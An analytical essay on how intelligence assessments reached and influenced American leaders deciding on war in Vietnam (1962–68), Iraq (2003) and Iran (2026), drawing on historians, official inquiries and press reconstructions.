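In the autumn of 1962, Ford and his colleagues in the office that wrote the National Intelligence Estimates began work on NIE 53-63, about South Vietnam. In their draft, they predicted that the struggle would be "protracted and costly" at best. They listed weak commanders, poor morale, distrust between peasants and soldiers, and communist agents inside the army.

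McCone, the CIA's director, rejected the draft in February 1963 and told the analysts to consult "the people who know Vietnam best", most of whom were responsible for making the policy work. General Paul Harkins, the American commander in Saigon, saw "steady and notable progress". Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, objected to a passage about South Vietnamese soldiers abusing villagers because Radio Hanoi made the same charge. Yet officers back from the field had privately confirmed such abuses. The final version, dated 17 April, began with the judgment that communist progress "has been blunted" and that the situation was improving. Three weeks later, riots broke out in the city of Hue against President Ngo Dinh Diem, and unrest soon spread through much of the country.

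McCone had been pessimistic about Vietnam in 1962. Ford thinks he overruled the analysts largely because their office had failed to foresee the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and McCone had been right. He had lost some confidence in the office's judgement and did not want to issue another estimate that contradicted most of the president's advisers. He later apologized to Sherman Kent, who ran the office.

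The more optimistic rewrite of the estimate did not encourage escalation. McNamara, the defence secretary, was planning to bring the advisers home, starting with 1,000 by the end of 1963, and good news supported that plan. The pessimistic draft would have undermined it, and might just as easily have led Kennedy to send more men as to give up. When officials recognized how bad things were, most of them looked for stronger measures.

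South Vietnamese officials also made up statistics to please their superiors, and American commanders passed the figures on. McNamara had ordered the command in Saigon to send only finished reports, so nobody in Washington could check the raw facts. In December 1963 McCone concluded that the figures Washington had used to judge the war were "grossly in error".

In November 1963 a group of South Vietnamese generals, with American encouragement, overthrew Diem and killed him. McCone had warned Kennedy in October that one coup would lead to others, and in 1964 South Vietnam had seven governments. But opinion within the CIA had been divided. In August the CIA analyst George Carver had argued that leaving Diem in power was riskier than trying to remove him.

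### Would bombing work?

Early in 1964 Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of policy planning, proposed threatening to bomb North Vietnam and carrying out the threat if necessary. He thought its leader, Ho Chi Minh, would call off the war in the South to protect the industry he had built. Twelve officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies, led by Rostow's subordinate Robert Johnson, examined the idea for several weeks and concluded that it would probably fail. They thought North Vietnam's leaders cared more about controlling all of Vietnam than about their factories. Even if the North cut its support for the Viet Cong, South Vietnam would still need a much better government to win. They also warned that failure after bombing might harm the United States more than failure without it, because the country would have committed itself more deeply.

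Before the group had finished, Rostow told Rusk, the secretary of state, that the plan could work. Ford found no sign that Rostow later told Rusk what the group had concluded.

Officials then tested the idea in two war games. In April 1964, players representing North Vietnam responded to American bombing by sending more troops south. The American side then had to choose between a much larger war, which might bring in China, and a retreat that would damage its prestige. The air force chief, Curtis LeMay, complained that the organizers had rigged the game. In September senior officials, including LeMay and McGeorge Bundy, played a second version themselves, and it also ended in stalemate. The player acting as president sent Marines to South Vietnam on 26 February 1965 in the game, and real Marines landed there on 8 March. The results of both games depended on how the players expected North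 Vietnam to behave, so they were further expert opinion rather than independent evidence.

In November 1964, after the Viet Cong attacked an American air base, Johnson asked William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and an assistant secretary of state, to prepare options for attacking the North. An intelligence panel in Bundy's group advised that most North Vietnamese lived in villages that could largely support themselves, and that their leaders would probably accept some destruction in a test of wills. On 19 November Rusk, McNamara and Bundy reported to Johnson without mentioning the panel's doubts, and the final report also omitted them.

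The formal estimates were not always pessimistic about bombing. In October 1964 the intelligence agencies judged that gradually increasing air attacks would probably make North Vietnam suspend its military attacks in the South for a time. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented and predicted more attacks, which soon followed. Another estimate that month described defeatism and "a general petering out of the war effort" in South Vietnam. According to Ford, such judgements strengthened the argument for extraordinary measures.

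### What defeat would cost

In March 1964 the National Security Council adopted the "domino" theory as official policy: if South Vietnam fell, most of South-East Asia would probably fall to communism or come to terms with it. The White House did not ask the CIA's senior estimators whether this was true until about ten weeks later. They answered on 9 June that defeat would be "profoundly damaging" to the American position in the region, but they thought no other country, except possibly Cambodia, would quickly turn communist as a result.

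This answer might have mattered more than any estimate of the chances of winning. Suppose, with invented figures, that escalation would do the United States 30 units of harm and had a 40 per cent chance of saving South Vietnam. If losing the country meant losing the whole region, at a cost of 100, the expected harm from escalating would be

30 + 0.6 × 100 = 90,

which is slightly better than accepting defeat. If only South Vietnam would fall, at a cost of 20, the expected harm from escalating would be 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 42, more than twice the cost of defeat. Even certain victory would cost 30, so no estimate of the odds could justify fighting.

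The analysts' answer had no visible effect. McCone disagreed with them, and in September he told Johnson that losing Vietnam would mean losing South-East Asia. Richard Helms, a later CIA director, sent Johnson another sharp critique of the domino theory in September 1967, when the United States was much more deeply committed.

### Pessimists who wanted more force

Ball, the under secretary of state, was the most outspoken senior official to argue against escalation. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page critique that drew on Robert Johnson's study and compared escalation to riding a tiger, because the rider could not be sure of choosing where to get off. According to Ford's *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam*, Ball recalled that Rusk and McGeorge Bundy treated the critique as a distraction from the question of how to win.

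Other officials were just as worried about South Vietnam but drew the opposite conclusion. In May 1964 McCone, McNamara and William Bundy told Johnson that, without action against the North, there was at least an even chance that South Vietnam and Laos would soon be very hard to save. That September Ray Cline, who ran the CIA's analysis, wrote that the United States "must go all out", using its own forces as well as covert operations and counterinsurgency.

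McCone's best-known warning came on 2 April 1965, after the bombing had begun and the first Marines had landed. He wrote that American troops would find themselves fighting in the jungle "in a military effort that we cannot win". He was arguing for much heavier bombing rather than withdrawal, and he later named fuel supplies, power stations and air defences as targets. Ford quotes him supporting the decision on ground operations, while insisting that only a change of mind in Hanoi could make the Viet Cong submit.

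When McCone resigned that month, he repeated his advice in a farewell note, and Johnson asked his friend Clark Clifford to assess it. Clifford later recalled reasoning that if large-scale bombing was the only way to avoid defeat, "then we should not escalate at all". McCone and Clifford could agree that the current plan would fail and still give opposite advice, because the forecast did not determine how much force was worth using.

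McCone's advice may not have been safer than the policy he criticized. In February he had wanted the bombing to begin in the southern part of North Vietnam and move north slowly, because deep strikes were more likely to bring China into the war. By April he was willing to run that risk. The previous autumn, William Bundy had privately asked two members of his group whether a severe communist response could force a choice between defeat and using tactical nuclear weapons, which he thought would be catastrophic. Johnson's gradual bombing failed to stop North Vietnam, but China did not enter the war on the scale that it had in Korea. Nobody can know whether China would have limited its involvement if Johnson had followed McCone's advice.

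### Counting the enemy in 1967

By 1967 the American command in Saigon, under General William Westmoreland, was claiming steady progress and estimated enemy strength at just under 300,000. Many CIA analysts thought it was about 500,000. Most of the difference came from part-time guerrillas and village militias, whose numbers the command had barely revised for years.

The command had political reasons to keep its lower figure. In August Westmoreland's deputy, Creighton Abrams, sent a cable arguing that the militias should be left out of the count. He wrote that including them would raise the total to between 420,000 and 431,000, that "we have been projecting an image of success", and that journalists would draw a gloomy conclusion from the higher number.

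In September, Helms sent Carver, by then his special assistant for Vietnam, to Saigon to negotiate a figure. Carver reported that the officers there seemed to be under orders not to go above 300,000. Three days into the talks, he gave way and accepted an estimate that gave no number for the militias. Some participants said Helms had ordered him to settle. Carver denied it, and Helms did not remember giving the order, although he said he had wanted the dispute out of the way.

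The estimate published in November put enemy strength at 188,000 to 208,000 troops and guerrillas, down from 285,000 to 305,000 in the previous year's estimate. Much of the drop came from a change in who was counted. The text explained this change, but the summary gave only the new figures.

Carver's defenders reasonably argued that leaving the militias out could be sound analysis, because evidence about them was thin and a villager who occasionally laid traps was not equivalent to a soldier. But the command also told the press that enemy strength had dropped by 43,000, and two of its former intelligence officers later testified that the ceiling of 300,000 had been set for political reasons.

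Rovner found that Johnson's administration simply ignored unwelcome estimates in 1964. Johnson had little need for the CIA's endorsement then. He had not publicly committed himself to a larger war, and he was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, whom he portrayed as the war candidate. Only two senators voted against the August resolution that authorized him to use force. By 1967 he had staked his presidency on a war that a growing number of Americans opposed, and a dissenting estimate could do real damage if it leaked.

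Ford's history supports this account of the timing. In the summer of 1967 the White House began a campaign to build public support for the war, and Rostow, now Johnson's national security adviser, chaired meetings that CIA officers had to attend. That September, according to Carver's deputy George Allen, Rostow asked the agency for a list of only favourable developments. Helms sent one with a note protesting that it did not give a true picture, and Rostow removed the note before passing the list to Johnson. But most of the pressure Ford describes came from commanders and aides, so Johnson's own role is less certain.

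### The Tet offensive

On 30 January 1968, during the Tet holiday, communist forces began attacks across South Vietnam that reached 39 of its 44 provincial capitals within two days. A small group of CIA analysts in Saigon, led by Bob Layton, had written on 8 December 1967 that the enemy was preparing an all-out effort and that the result would probably determine the future of the war.

Analysts at CIA headquarters disagreed with Layton's paper and expected the enemy to continue a long war of attrition. Carver forwarded the paper to Rostow with a note that it did not represent the agency's considered view. Carver had grown optimistic about the war, and in March 1967 he had told Rostow that there was a good chance of unmistakable improvement within about eighteen months. Tet surprised Washington partly because the CIA itself had told the White House to discount the best warning, and not only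 because Johnson was reluctant to hear bad news.

### Did Johnson know the odds?

*The Irony of Vietnam* (Gelb and Betts, 1979) argues that presidents escalated because they were determined not to lose, even though they knew the risks and their ally's weaknesses and had no illusions about the outcome. If this is right, more pessimistic estimates would have told them little they did not already believe.

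Johnson's own words are good evidence for this view. In March 1964 General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that Johnson did not want to lose South Vietnam before the November election, or to get the country into a war. On 30 December 1964 Johnson cabled Taylor, by then ambassador in Saigon, "I have never felt that this war will be won from the air." He was ready to send more Americans to fight on the ground instead. His choice of gradual bombing over the heavier attacks that the Joint Chiefs wanted also suggests that he was trying to put off defeat without starting a bigger war.

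The other explanation is that Johnson's advisory system kept the doubts from being fully debated. Jost, whose data link closed advisory systems to failure in crises, attributes Johnson's small circle of advisers to his fear of leaks. Chester Cooper, a White House staff member, recalled that Johnson listened to people who told him he was right and there was no alternative. Vice President Hubert Humphrey and several State Department officials lost their influence over Vietnam policy. In July 1964 McCone had to ask Johnson for more chances to talk in person.

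Johnson could know the odds were poor without having heard the case for a different policy. At the first meeting of a Vietnam task force in February 1964, Rusk ruled out any planning for withdrawal. That November, Johnson asked William Bundy's group how to expand the war, but did not ask whether to expand it. Nobody in these exercises was assigned to compare the consequences of leaving in 1965 with those of leaving several years later, after many more deaths.

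Neither explanation fits 1963 well. Kennedy consulted more widely than Johnson, but he and his advisers did have illusions about the war, because officials in Saigon and Washington had distorted the reports. That September, he asked a general and a diplomat whether they had visited the same country, because they had given him opposite accounts of South Vietnam.

President Johnson's closed circle of advisers best explains how he came to approve the bombing in February 1965. Three groups of officials had tested the idea and found it doubtful, but Ford found little sign that their conclusions reached the president. He already doubted that bombing could win the war, but he might have learned from Robert Johnson's group that it could make a later withdrawal more damaging. But a fuller debate might not have made him more cautious, because McCone and the Joint Chiefs would have used it to argue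 for heavier attacks.

Gelb and Betts explain the decision to send ground troops better. In February 1965 Taylor cabled that American soldiers were unsuited to guerrilla war in Asia and would struggle to tell enemies from friendly farmers. At a meeting on 20 April, McCone told Johnson that the United States was drifting into a fight it could not get out of. Johnson heard these warnings, sought other opinions on McCone's last memorandum, and sent more troops anyway.

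Their account also fits Johnson's persistence in 1967. Rostow had warned him that journalists would seize on the earlier undercount of enemy forces, so he knew the count was in dispute. He kept to the policy even though McNamara, one of the most powerful men in his circle, had lost faith in it, partly because of a CIA study. McNamara had requested the study in 1966, and it concluded that planned American measures were unlikely to deter North Vietnam.

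Johnson changed course only after Tet. Westmoreland wanted another 206,000 troops. Eugene McCarthy, an antiwar candidate, had won 42 per cent of the vote in New Hampshire's Democratic primary. Clifford, who had replaced McNamara as defence secretary, also came to doubt the war. CIA analysts forecast continued stalemate and advised that more bombing would not significantly weaken North Vietnam, much as they had for years. On 31 March Johnson cut back the bombing and announced that he would not run again. Carver later judged that the CIA's studies of the bombing had probably been the agency's most important contribution to that decision.

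## Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026: what happened to the assessments

Before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, US intelligence analysts wrongly judged that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. They also doubted that he was working with al-Qaeda and warned that Iraq would be hard to govern after an invasion, and they were largely right about both. George W. Bush's administration based its public case on the weapons judgement, contradicted the doubts about al-Qaeda and made little use of the warnings about the aftermath. Richard Kerr, a former CIA deputy director who led a review for the agency, found it ironic that officials had neglected the accurate analysis while welcoming the mistaken one.

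### The weapons estimate of October 2002

Senate Democrats, not the White House, asked for the National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks and issued it on 1 October 2002, ten days before Congress finished voting to authorize war. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked.

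After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles. Saddam had ended his nuclear programme and destroyed his chemical weapons in 1991, but he kept other countries unsure what he still had, partly to deter Iran. Fearon's theory predicts this kind of bluff from a weak state with a dangerous neighbour.

Analysts had relied on thin evidence. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for biological weapons, and American analysts believed him although American officers had never questioned him. Satellite pictures also seemed to show more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites in 2002. The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb later found that the United States had begun photographing those sites much more often, so analysts would have seen more trucks even if activity there had not changed.

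Some officials disagreed at the time. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to build nuclear weapons. Energy Department specialists thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for enriching uranium. The classified estimate included these dissents, but the CIA left most of them and much of the hedging out of the version it published that month.

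### The doubts about al-Qaeda

The CIA had reports of contacts between Iraqi officials and al-Qaeda in the 1990s, but concluded that they did not amount to a working alliance. Vice President Dick Cheney nevertheless said in December 2001 that a meeting in Prague between one of the September 11 hijackers and an Iraqi intelligence officer was "pretty well confirmed". The CIA and the FBI came to doubt that the two men had met. A Pentagon policy office also wrote its own assessments, which described closer ties than the agencies' analysts did, and presented them to senior officials. The Pentagon's inspector general later called this inappropriate, though not illegal.

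In 2008 the Senate Intelligence Committee compared the Bush administration's speeches with the intelligence available at the time. It found that the statements about weapons mostly matched what the agencies had believed, although they left out the agencies' disagreements. The intelligence did not support the administration's suggestions that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a partnership.

The analysts had also addressed the danger Bush stressed most, that Saddam might give weapons to terrorists. Pillar, in an article quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), points out that they thought this unlikely unless the United States invaded and tried to overthrow him.

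### The papers on the aftermath

In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across the American intelligence agencies, issued two papers on what might follow an invasion. Pillar, who supervised the papers, has said that the agencies began them on their own initiative. Analysts expected building a stable democracy to be long, difficult and turbulent. They saw a significant chance that Iraq's communities would fight one another unless an occupying army prevented it. They also warned that members of the old regime might join terrorists in a guerrilla war, and that al-Qaeda would try to exploit the occupation.

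Most of this happened. When the Senate committee published the papers in 2007, some Republican members objected that it had picked out the passages that looked best in hindsight. The objection is fair for the guerrilla war, which was a small part of the papers, but less convincing for fighting between communities, which was one of the main findings.

### What four inquiries found about pressure

None of the four main official inquiries found that political leaders had ordered analysts to change their findings on Iraq's weapons. In 2004 the Senate committee concluded that the underlying reports did not support most of the estimate's major judgements. It blamed groupthink and said it found no evidence that officials tried to coerce analysts. Three of its Democrats disagreed about the pressure, noting that the CIA's ombudsman for politicization complaints had called the administration's "hammering"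 on Iraq harder than any he had seen in 32 years.

Silberman and Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" about almost everything to do with Iraq's weapons. Analysts told their commission that they had never altered a judgement because of political pressure, but the commission added that the climate had not encouraged scepticism. Bush had not authorized the commission to investigate how leaders used the intelligence.

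In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 inquiry found no sign that policy concerns had distorted the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments. But it criticized the dossier that Tony Blair's government published in September 2002 for taking its judgements to the limit of the available intelligence and leaving out warnings about how thin that intelligence was. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the dossier's text, but it found that Blair had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and that ministers should have challenged the assessments. Chilcot also found that officials had identified the dangers of the aftermath before the invasion, and so rejected the defence that these were visible only in hindsight.

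These findings are good evidence against direct orders, which would probably have left documents or angry witnesses. They are weaker evidence against indirect politicization, because analysts who adjusted to what their superiors wanted might not have noticed, and those who did would have had good reason not to admit it.

### Honest error or hardened findings

Jervis thinks the analysts' mistake was mostly honest. Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden programmes from inspectors and behaved as if he were still hiding something. Intelligence services in France and Germany, whose governments opposed the war, also believed he probably had some banned weapons. Jervis thinks American analysts should have been much less certain, but that a careful analyst would not have concluded from the evidence available in 2002 that Iraq had disarmed.

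Jervis also argues that if political pressure explained the estimates, they would have moved towards the administration's preferences on every subject, but the estimates on al-Qaeda never did. Jami Miscik, who ran the CIA's analysis, threatened to resign unless the White House stopped pressing her on that subject. The political scientist Daniel Nexon replies in Duck of Minerva that officials may resist where they expect to win and give way elsewhere, so Miscik's threat is compatible with pressure on the weapons estimate. Nexon's reply rebuts one of Jervis's arguments but doesn't show that analysts gave way on weapons.

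Rovner (2012) attributes the flawed estimates to a "complete collapse" in relations between leaders and the agencies, and argues that pressure led analysts to present worst-case scenarios as findings. British minutes from July 2002 support the idea that analysts knew what leaders wanted. In them, the head of MI6, just back from Washington, reports that intelligence and facts "were being fixed around the policy". Pillar observes that the agencies' public review of worldwide threats in 2001 did not mention Iraqi nuclear weapons or stockpiles of chemical or biological ones, yet the following year analysts were confident that the stockpiles existed.

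Some of that change came from new evidence, such as the aluminium tubes and the misleading satellite pictures, which analysts might have misread under any president. Honest error is therefore the best explanation for their belief that Iraq had weapons. Pressure more plausibly explains their certainty, and above all the public versions of the assessments in both countries, from which officials removed doubts that analysts had written down.

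### Would a correct estimate have prevented the war?

Pillar thinks the estimate had little to do with the decision. Neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, read all of it before the war, and the administration's public campaign began before the agencies wrote it. According to staff who kept the copies, only six senators and a handful of representatives looked at it before voting.

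Events in early 2003 come close to a test of whether better intelligence would have changed the decision to invade Iraq. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding weapons stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Bush and Blair took the failure to find weapons as a sign that Saddam was hiding them well, and invaded less than two weeks later. Bush later said that he would have made the same decision even if he had known the truth, although he had an interest in saying so.

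An honest estimate would have been uncertain, and its effect would have depended on how costly leaders expected the war to be. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving Saddam in power would do 100 units of harm if he had the weapons and 20 if he did not. If the chance that he had them is p, the expected harm from leaving him is

100p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 80p.

| Chance that Iraq has weapons | Expected harm from leaving Saddam | If leaders expect an easy war (30 units) | If leaders expect a hard occupation (70 units) |
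|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96 | Invade | Invade |
| 50% | 60 | Invade | Do not invade |

In this example, correcting both the weapons estimate and the forecast of the aftermath would have prevented the war, but correcting only one would not have. The agencies had already given leaders a reasonable forecast of the aftermath, and if leaders had taken it seriously, they would have had much more reason to ask how good the weapons evidence was.

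A more cautious estimate might have had the most effect in London. Blair's legal case rested on Iraq's failure to disarm, and 149 members of Parliament voted against the war even with the existing estimate. But the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said days before the invasion that the United States could manage without British troops. As Jervis suggested, Bush was probably easiest to persuade when he took office, before he had settled on removing Saddam.

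### What Trump heard about Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. President Donald Trump had already heard two very different forecasts of how an attack would go. One came from the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who visited the White House on 11 February. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), a reconstruction first published in the *New York Times*, reports that Netanyahu's team promised almost certain victory. They expected to destroy Iran's missile programme within weeks. They also thought Iran would be too weak to block the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes, and that bombing could help Iranians overthrow the government.

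American analysts examined these claims overnight. They thought the United States could kill Khamenei and cripple Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours, but that the forecasts of an uprising and a new secular government were "detached from reality". The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told Trump the next day that the scenarios for regime change were "farcical". Trump answered that regime change would be "their problem", and remained interested in killing Iran's leaders and dismantling its armed forces.

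About a week before the war, the National Intelligence Council completed a report that reached a similar conclusion. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Intel report warns large-scale war 'unlikely' to oust Iran's regime* (2026), the council expected Iran's clerics and soldiers to follow their succession plans after either a limited or a large attack. The council does not seem to have considered a ground invasion or a Kurdish rebellion. The White House did not say whether Trump had been briefed on the report.

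The fullest account of the warnings appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* on 25 August. According to Ynet's summary, *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026), Trump called Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, to the Oval Office days before the attack and asked whether a full-scale assault was the right move. Gabbard warned that killing Khamenei could bring a harder-line government more willing to seek nuclear weapons. She also said Iran would probably move to close the strait and would attack American forces and allies.

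Other officials gave Trump conflicting advice. The Jerusalem Post's *Gabbard warned Donald Trump an Iran attack could close Hormuz* reports that Vice President JD Vance urged him to negotiate, because sanctions were already hurting Iran and failed talks would make a later attack look more legitimate. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeatedly said they could manage any complications. Caine had also warned that a long campaign would badly deplete American munitions stocks and that securing the strait would be very difficult. He told Trump it was not his role to recommend for or against war.

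Crosscheck's *The Oval Office Warnings Before the Iran War* (2026) objects to headlines claiming that Trump "ignored" a warning, because he heard competing views and sided with the more aggressive one. The objection is fair with regard to advice. But American analysts were better placed than the people urging an attack to forecast how Iran would respond. Netanyahu wanted American help, and Caine told Trump that Israeli officials habitually oversold their plans.

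Trump also had a case for acting that did not depend on regime change. Netanyahu argued that a later war would be worse, because Iran would have time to speed up its missile production and shield its nuclear programme. The officials who heard him also knew that Iran could build missiles and drones much faster than the United States could build interceptors. In March, Ratcliffe told senators that Iran had been rebuilding its missile arsenal at an "alarming" rate (Al-Monitor, 2026). At the final meeting on 26 February, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, advised against a war for regime change but said that a war against the missile programme could achieve its goal.

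### How intelligence encouraged the attack

The agencies gave Trump reasons for caution, but also an opportunity to attack. The CIA learned that Khamenei and other senior officials would be at his compound in Tehran on the morning of 28 February. Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues report in *All the President's men* that this discovery determined the timing of the attack, which the two countries had planned for the night. The discovery also made further delay look risky, because such a target might not appear again. But it did not cause the decision by itself, since several advisers thought that Trump had effectively made up his mind weeks earlier.

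Recent successes had made Trump more confident too. American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January without losing anyone, and Iran had responded weakly when the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Caine told him that every option in Iran would be much harder than the Venezuelan raid. When the commentator Tucker Carlson asked how he knew a war would be all right, Trump replied, "Because it always is."

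The CIA's forecast left room for optimism because it described several possible outcomes of Khamenei's death without saying with confidence which would occur. According to Mazzetti and colleagues, a number of senior officials seized on the scenario in which a pragmatic faction of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, took control and made concessions. Officials would have found it harder to plan around that scenario if analysts had given it, for example, a 10 per cent chance and a hard-line successor 60 per cent. In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, some officials became more cautious when they saw numbers. But the CIA's analysts may have had no sound basis for any figures.

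### The administration's account

Members of the administration gave conflicting accounts of what they had expected. On 16 March, after Iran had struck five Gulf states, Trump said, "Nobody expected that. We were shocked." Three sources said this was untrue, according to *Trump was warned of likely Iranian retaliation on Gulf allies, sources say* (Landay, Stewart and Banco, 2026). One said the intelligence had listed such attacks as possible but not certain. Hegseth, by contrast, said of the strait's closure, "We planned for it", according to *Missing Intelligence*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI.

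Two days after Trump's remark, Gabbard and Ratcliffe testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee. In an exchange included in a March 2026 press release from Senator Angus King's office, Gabbard confirmed that the agencies had long expected Iran to use the strait in this way. Ratcliffe said that Iran had specific plans to hit energy sites across the region, and that the Pentagon and the State Department had taken protective measures. King asked whether anyone had told the president about the strait, and neither answered directly. The Washington Times (2026) nevertheless reported their testimony as showing that Trump and the Pentagon had known the strait was a likely target.

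The administration has a better defence on one point. It said its aims were to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, stop Iran from arming allied militias and keep it from getting a nuclear weapon. If those were its aims, a forecast that the regime would survive was no reason to call off the war. But Trump also urged Iranians to overthrow their government, demanded unconditional surrender and said he should help choose the next leader. He seems to have accepted the analysts' forecast when deciding to attack but set it aside when describing victory.

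As in 2003, some public claims went well beyond the intelligence. The administration said that Iran could build a nuclear bomb within two to four weeks and would soon have a missile able to reach the United States. Gabbard wrote in her testimony that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity since the strikes of June 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that she left this out when she spoke, and that Senator Mark Warner accused her of omitting what contradicted the president. In their annual threat assessment, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *John Ratcliffe and Tulsi Gabbard dance around whether Trump was properly briefed*, the intelligence agencies put a usable long-range missile as far off as 2035.

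Joe Kent, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned because he did not believe that Iran posed an imminent threat. Ratcliffe disagreed with him, and Gabbard said that only the president could decide what was imminent. Her answer allowed the administration to call the threat imminent without asking the agencies to endorse that claim. Price and Jalonick (2026) report in *U.S. intel assessment* that Gabbard had fired the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council the year before, after the release of a memo that contradicted the administration's grounds for deporting Venezuelans. The firing may have made other analysts more careful, although the council still produced an unwelcome report on Iran.

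### How far to trust the later accounts

By late August the war had killed about 3,000 Iranians and 18 American service members, and the Revolutionary Guard was still in control. When a war is failing, officials who had doubts beforehand have good reason to tell reporters about them, while those who encouraged it are better off keeping quiet. The many articles about Gabbard's meeting with Trump all rely on the same *Wall Street Journal* report, so they do not confirm one another.

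The most reliable evidence dates from before the war or from its first days, and it shows that the main warnings were not invented afterwards. The agencies' published 2025 threat assessment already listed regional strikes and disruption of shipping in the strait among the things Iran could do. Newspapers had described the National Intelligence Council's report and the CIA's scenarios by early March, when it was much less clear how the war would go.

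Their strength is less certain. In the early accounts, a harder-line successor was one of several possibilities, but some summaries of the August report call it likely. The descriptions of Vance changed in a similar way. In the first account, he leaned against an attack but argued that if the United States did strike, it should "go big and go fast". Later accounts put more weight on his opposition. Both descriptions can be accurate if he pressed for overwhelming force only once he thought war was coming, but readers in August might not have guessed that he had argued against a limited strike.

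The agencies made some mistakes. *The Biggest Intelligence Failure of the Iran War*, published by the Middle East Forum, which favours a hard line on Iran, argues that they underestimated the range of Iran's missiles and failed to predict attacks on industrial sites in Qatar and Oman. O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, blames the president's decisions at every stage. O'Neill is a retired CIA executive and might be expected to defend the analysts, but the record supports him on the regime's survival and the strait.

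An official inquiry could compare the briefings with these recollections, as the Iraq inquiries did. Brest (2026), in *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war*, reported in June that three inspectors general would review the war. Bridgeman and Goodman (2026), in *The Bipartisan Iran War Commission We Need*, have asked Congress to investigate the decision to fight as well.

### The two cases step by step

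The chain from information to a safer outcome broke at different steps in the two wars. The table covers the first four, because the fifth matters only when information has changed a leader's choice.

| Step | Iraq's weapons | Iraq after an invasion | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate information exists | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| It reaches the leader | Bush received the false judgement | Agencies circulated the papers, but what Bush took from them is unclear | Probably, by several accounts |
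| The leader believes it | Bush believed the false judgement | Little sign of it | Trump seems to have doubted the danger to the strait but accepted the doubts about regime change |
| It changes the choice | Probably not, though it helped to win support | No | No |

Responsible Statecraft's *Like Iraq, key intelligence before Iran strikes was ignored* argues that in both cases officials welcomed information that permitted action and sidelined information that limited it. The comparison fits the papers on Iraq's aftermath much better than the weapons estimate. Bush would still have believed that Saddam was armed if he had deferred completely to his analysts on weapons, whereas Trump would have expected the regime to survive and the strait to close if he had deferred to his in 2026.

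Politicization also mattered less in the Iran case. Bush needed support from Congress, allies and the public, and agreement among the agencies helped him get it. Trump made little effort to win over Congress or the public before attacking, so he needed the agencies' endorsement less. Rovner's model predicts that such a leader will neglect unwelcome estimates more often than he tries to change them.

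Trump's circle was also smaller. The Treasury and energy secretaries, who would have to deal with a disruption to oil supplies, did not attend the final meeting, and neither did Gabbard. Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, writes in an article published by USC Dornsife that the National Security Council had "hardly been seen" since Trump reorganized it in 2025. Jost would expect such a system to miscalculate more often. But several people did warn Trump about the strait, and he discounted the warning because he assumed that Iran would give in before it could close the strait. A larger meeting might only have repeated the warning.

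Both presidents could have used the warnings without abandoning their wars. Bush could have sent enough troops to keep order after Baghdad fell. RUSI argues that an administration expecting Iran's response would have put more missile defences in the Gulf states beforehand and might have attacked the Revolutionary Guard's small boats before Iran's larger warships.

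## Do leaders trust their own impressions of adversaries over intelligence?

Before the wars in Iraq and Iran, leaders weighed their agencies' assessments against what allies and advisers told them. A leader judging an adversary's intentions may also have met the adversary in person. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo found that leaders judge intentions largely from personal encounters and their own theories about the adversary, while intelligence services judge them largely from the adversary's weapons, which they are organized to count.

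### Three explanations and three cases

The cases are Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and America's view of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. Yarhi-Milo writes in an article from the same research, *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), that she reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. To learn the agencies' views, she read the American National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs) and the papers of the British Chiefs of Staff, who combined the intelligence of the three armed services.

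She compared three explanations of how people infer an adversary's intentions:

- **Capabilities:** they watch whether its military strength is growing.
- **Behaviour:** they watch for costly actions, such as invading a country or signing a binding treaty, because a state with different intentions would be less willing to take them.
- **Selective attention:** leaders notice what is vivid and what fits their expectations, and agencies notice what they are expert in. This is her own theory.

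For each explanation, she checked whether judgements changed when it predicted they would, and whether people cited the relevant evidence in their papers. Two of the three cases should have favoured the rival explanations, because Germany rearmed at an unprecedented rate in one and Mikhail Gorbachev made a series of very costly concessions in the other. Yet leaders did not treat weapons as their main evidence in any of the cases. They did respond to costly actions, but disagreed about which ones counted.

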